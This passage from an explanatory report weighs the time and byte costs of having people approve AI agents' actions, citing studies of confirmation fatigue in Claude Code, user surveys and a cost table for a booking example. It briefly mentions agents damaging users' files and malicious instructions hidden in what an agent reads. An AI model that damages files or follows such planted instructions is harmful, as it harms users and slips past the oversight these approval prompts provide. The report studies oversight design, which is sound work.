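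Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains a larger test with a worse result. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI assistant for programmers. The company paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A traveller approving each request would pass 50 prompts before the agent had finished a third of the booking.

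Anthropic has an interest in this result because it used the study to promote an automated check that replaces the prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm them. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, though that figure alone proves little, since most commands are safe. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real. He mainly wants independent confirmation of a separate claim, that the automated check stops malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

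Users' own reports are consistent with this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

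Part of the problem is what the prompts contain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, which may be one reason people refused far more often there than in Anthropic's test.

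#### Fewer prompts

Rules that users set in advance were of limited help in Yan's study. Another group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their total time, including setting the rules, was 129 seconds instead of 142, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. They also blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who approved each action individually.

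An automated reviewer saves more time. In a test where people approved most of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of them. But if an automated reviewer approves a booking, the hotel has no approval from the traveller to rely on in a dispute.

Those eight seconds are better spent on rare requests about something that matters. Salerno and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of them surely just want a different plan and haven't caught anything dangerous, but the rejections show that people read plans. For the traveller, the equivalent of a plan is the final basket. Approving the start of the session, each message to the clerk and the payment would take about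 32 seconds in all.

### Costs by level

The figures are for the booking unless otherwise noted in the table. Figures labeled "calculated" come from arithmetic on measured or counted values. Those labeled "assumed" also depend on a guess that a network round trip takes 50 milliseconds.

| Level | Cost | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Traveller confirms the link to the agent | 8 seconds, once per site | Calculated from Yan's timings |
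| Account | Bytes and processing | Almost nothing beyond the site's normal login | Estimate |
| Session | Traveller approves the token | 8 seconds per site, plus any login | Calculated from Yan's timings |
| Session | Token sent 180 times | 64 KB, or 0.5 KB compressed | Calculated |
| Session | Asking the authorisation server at every request | 9 seconds of waiting | Assumed |
| Request | Ed25519 headers | 80 KB, or about 66 KB compressed | Calculated from the draft's test vector |
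| Request | ML-DSA-44 headers | 646 KB | Calculated |
| Request | One Ed25519 check | 0.056 ms | Measured by Mysten Labs |
| Request | 180 Ed25519 checks | 10 ms | Calculated |
| Request | One uncached key fetch | 150 ms | Assumed |
| Request | Nonces, site with 1,000 requests a second | 3.84 MB for one minute, 5.5 GB for 24 hours | Calculated |
| Request | Signature headers in the logs, same site | 1.2 TB for 30 days | Calculated |
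| Transaction | Five signatures, made and checked | 0.46 ms | Calculated from Sie's timings |
| Transaction | Traveller approves the payment | 8 seconds | Calculated from Yan's timings |
| Transaction | Approving all 180 requests instead | 24 minutes | Calculated from Yan's timings |
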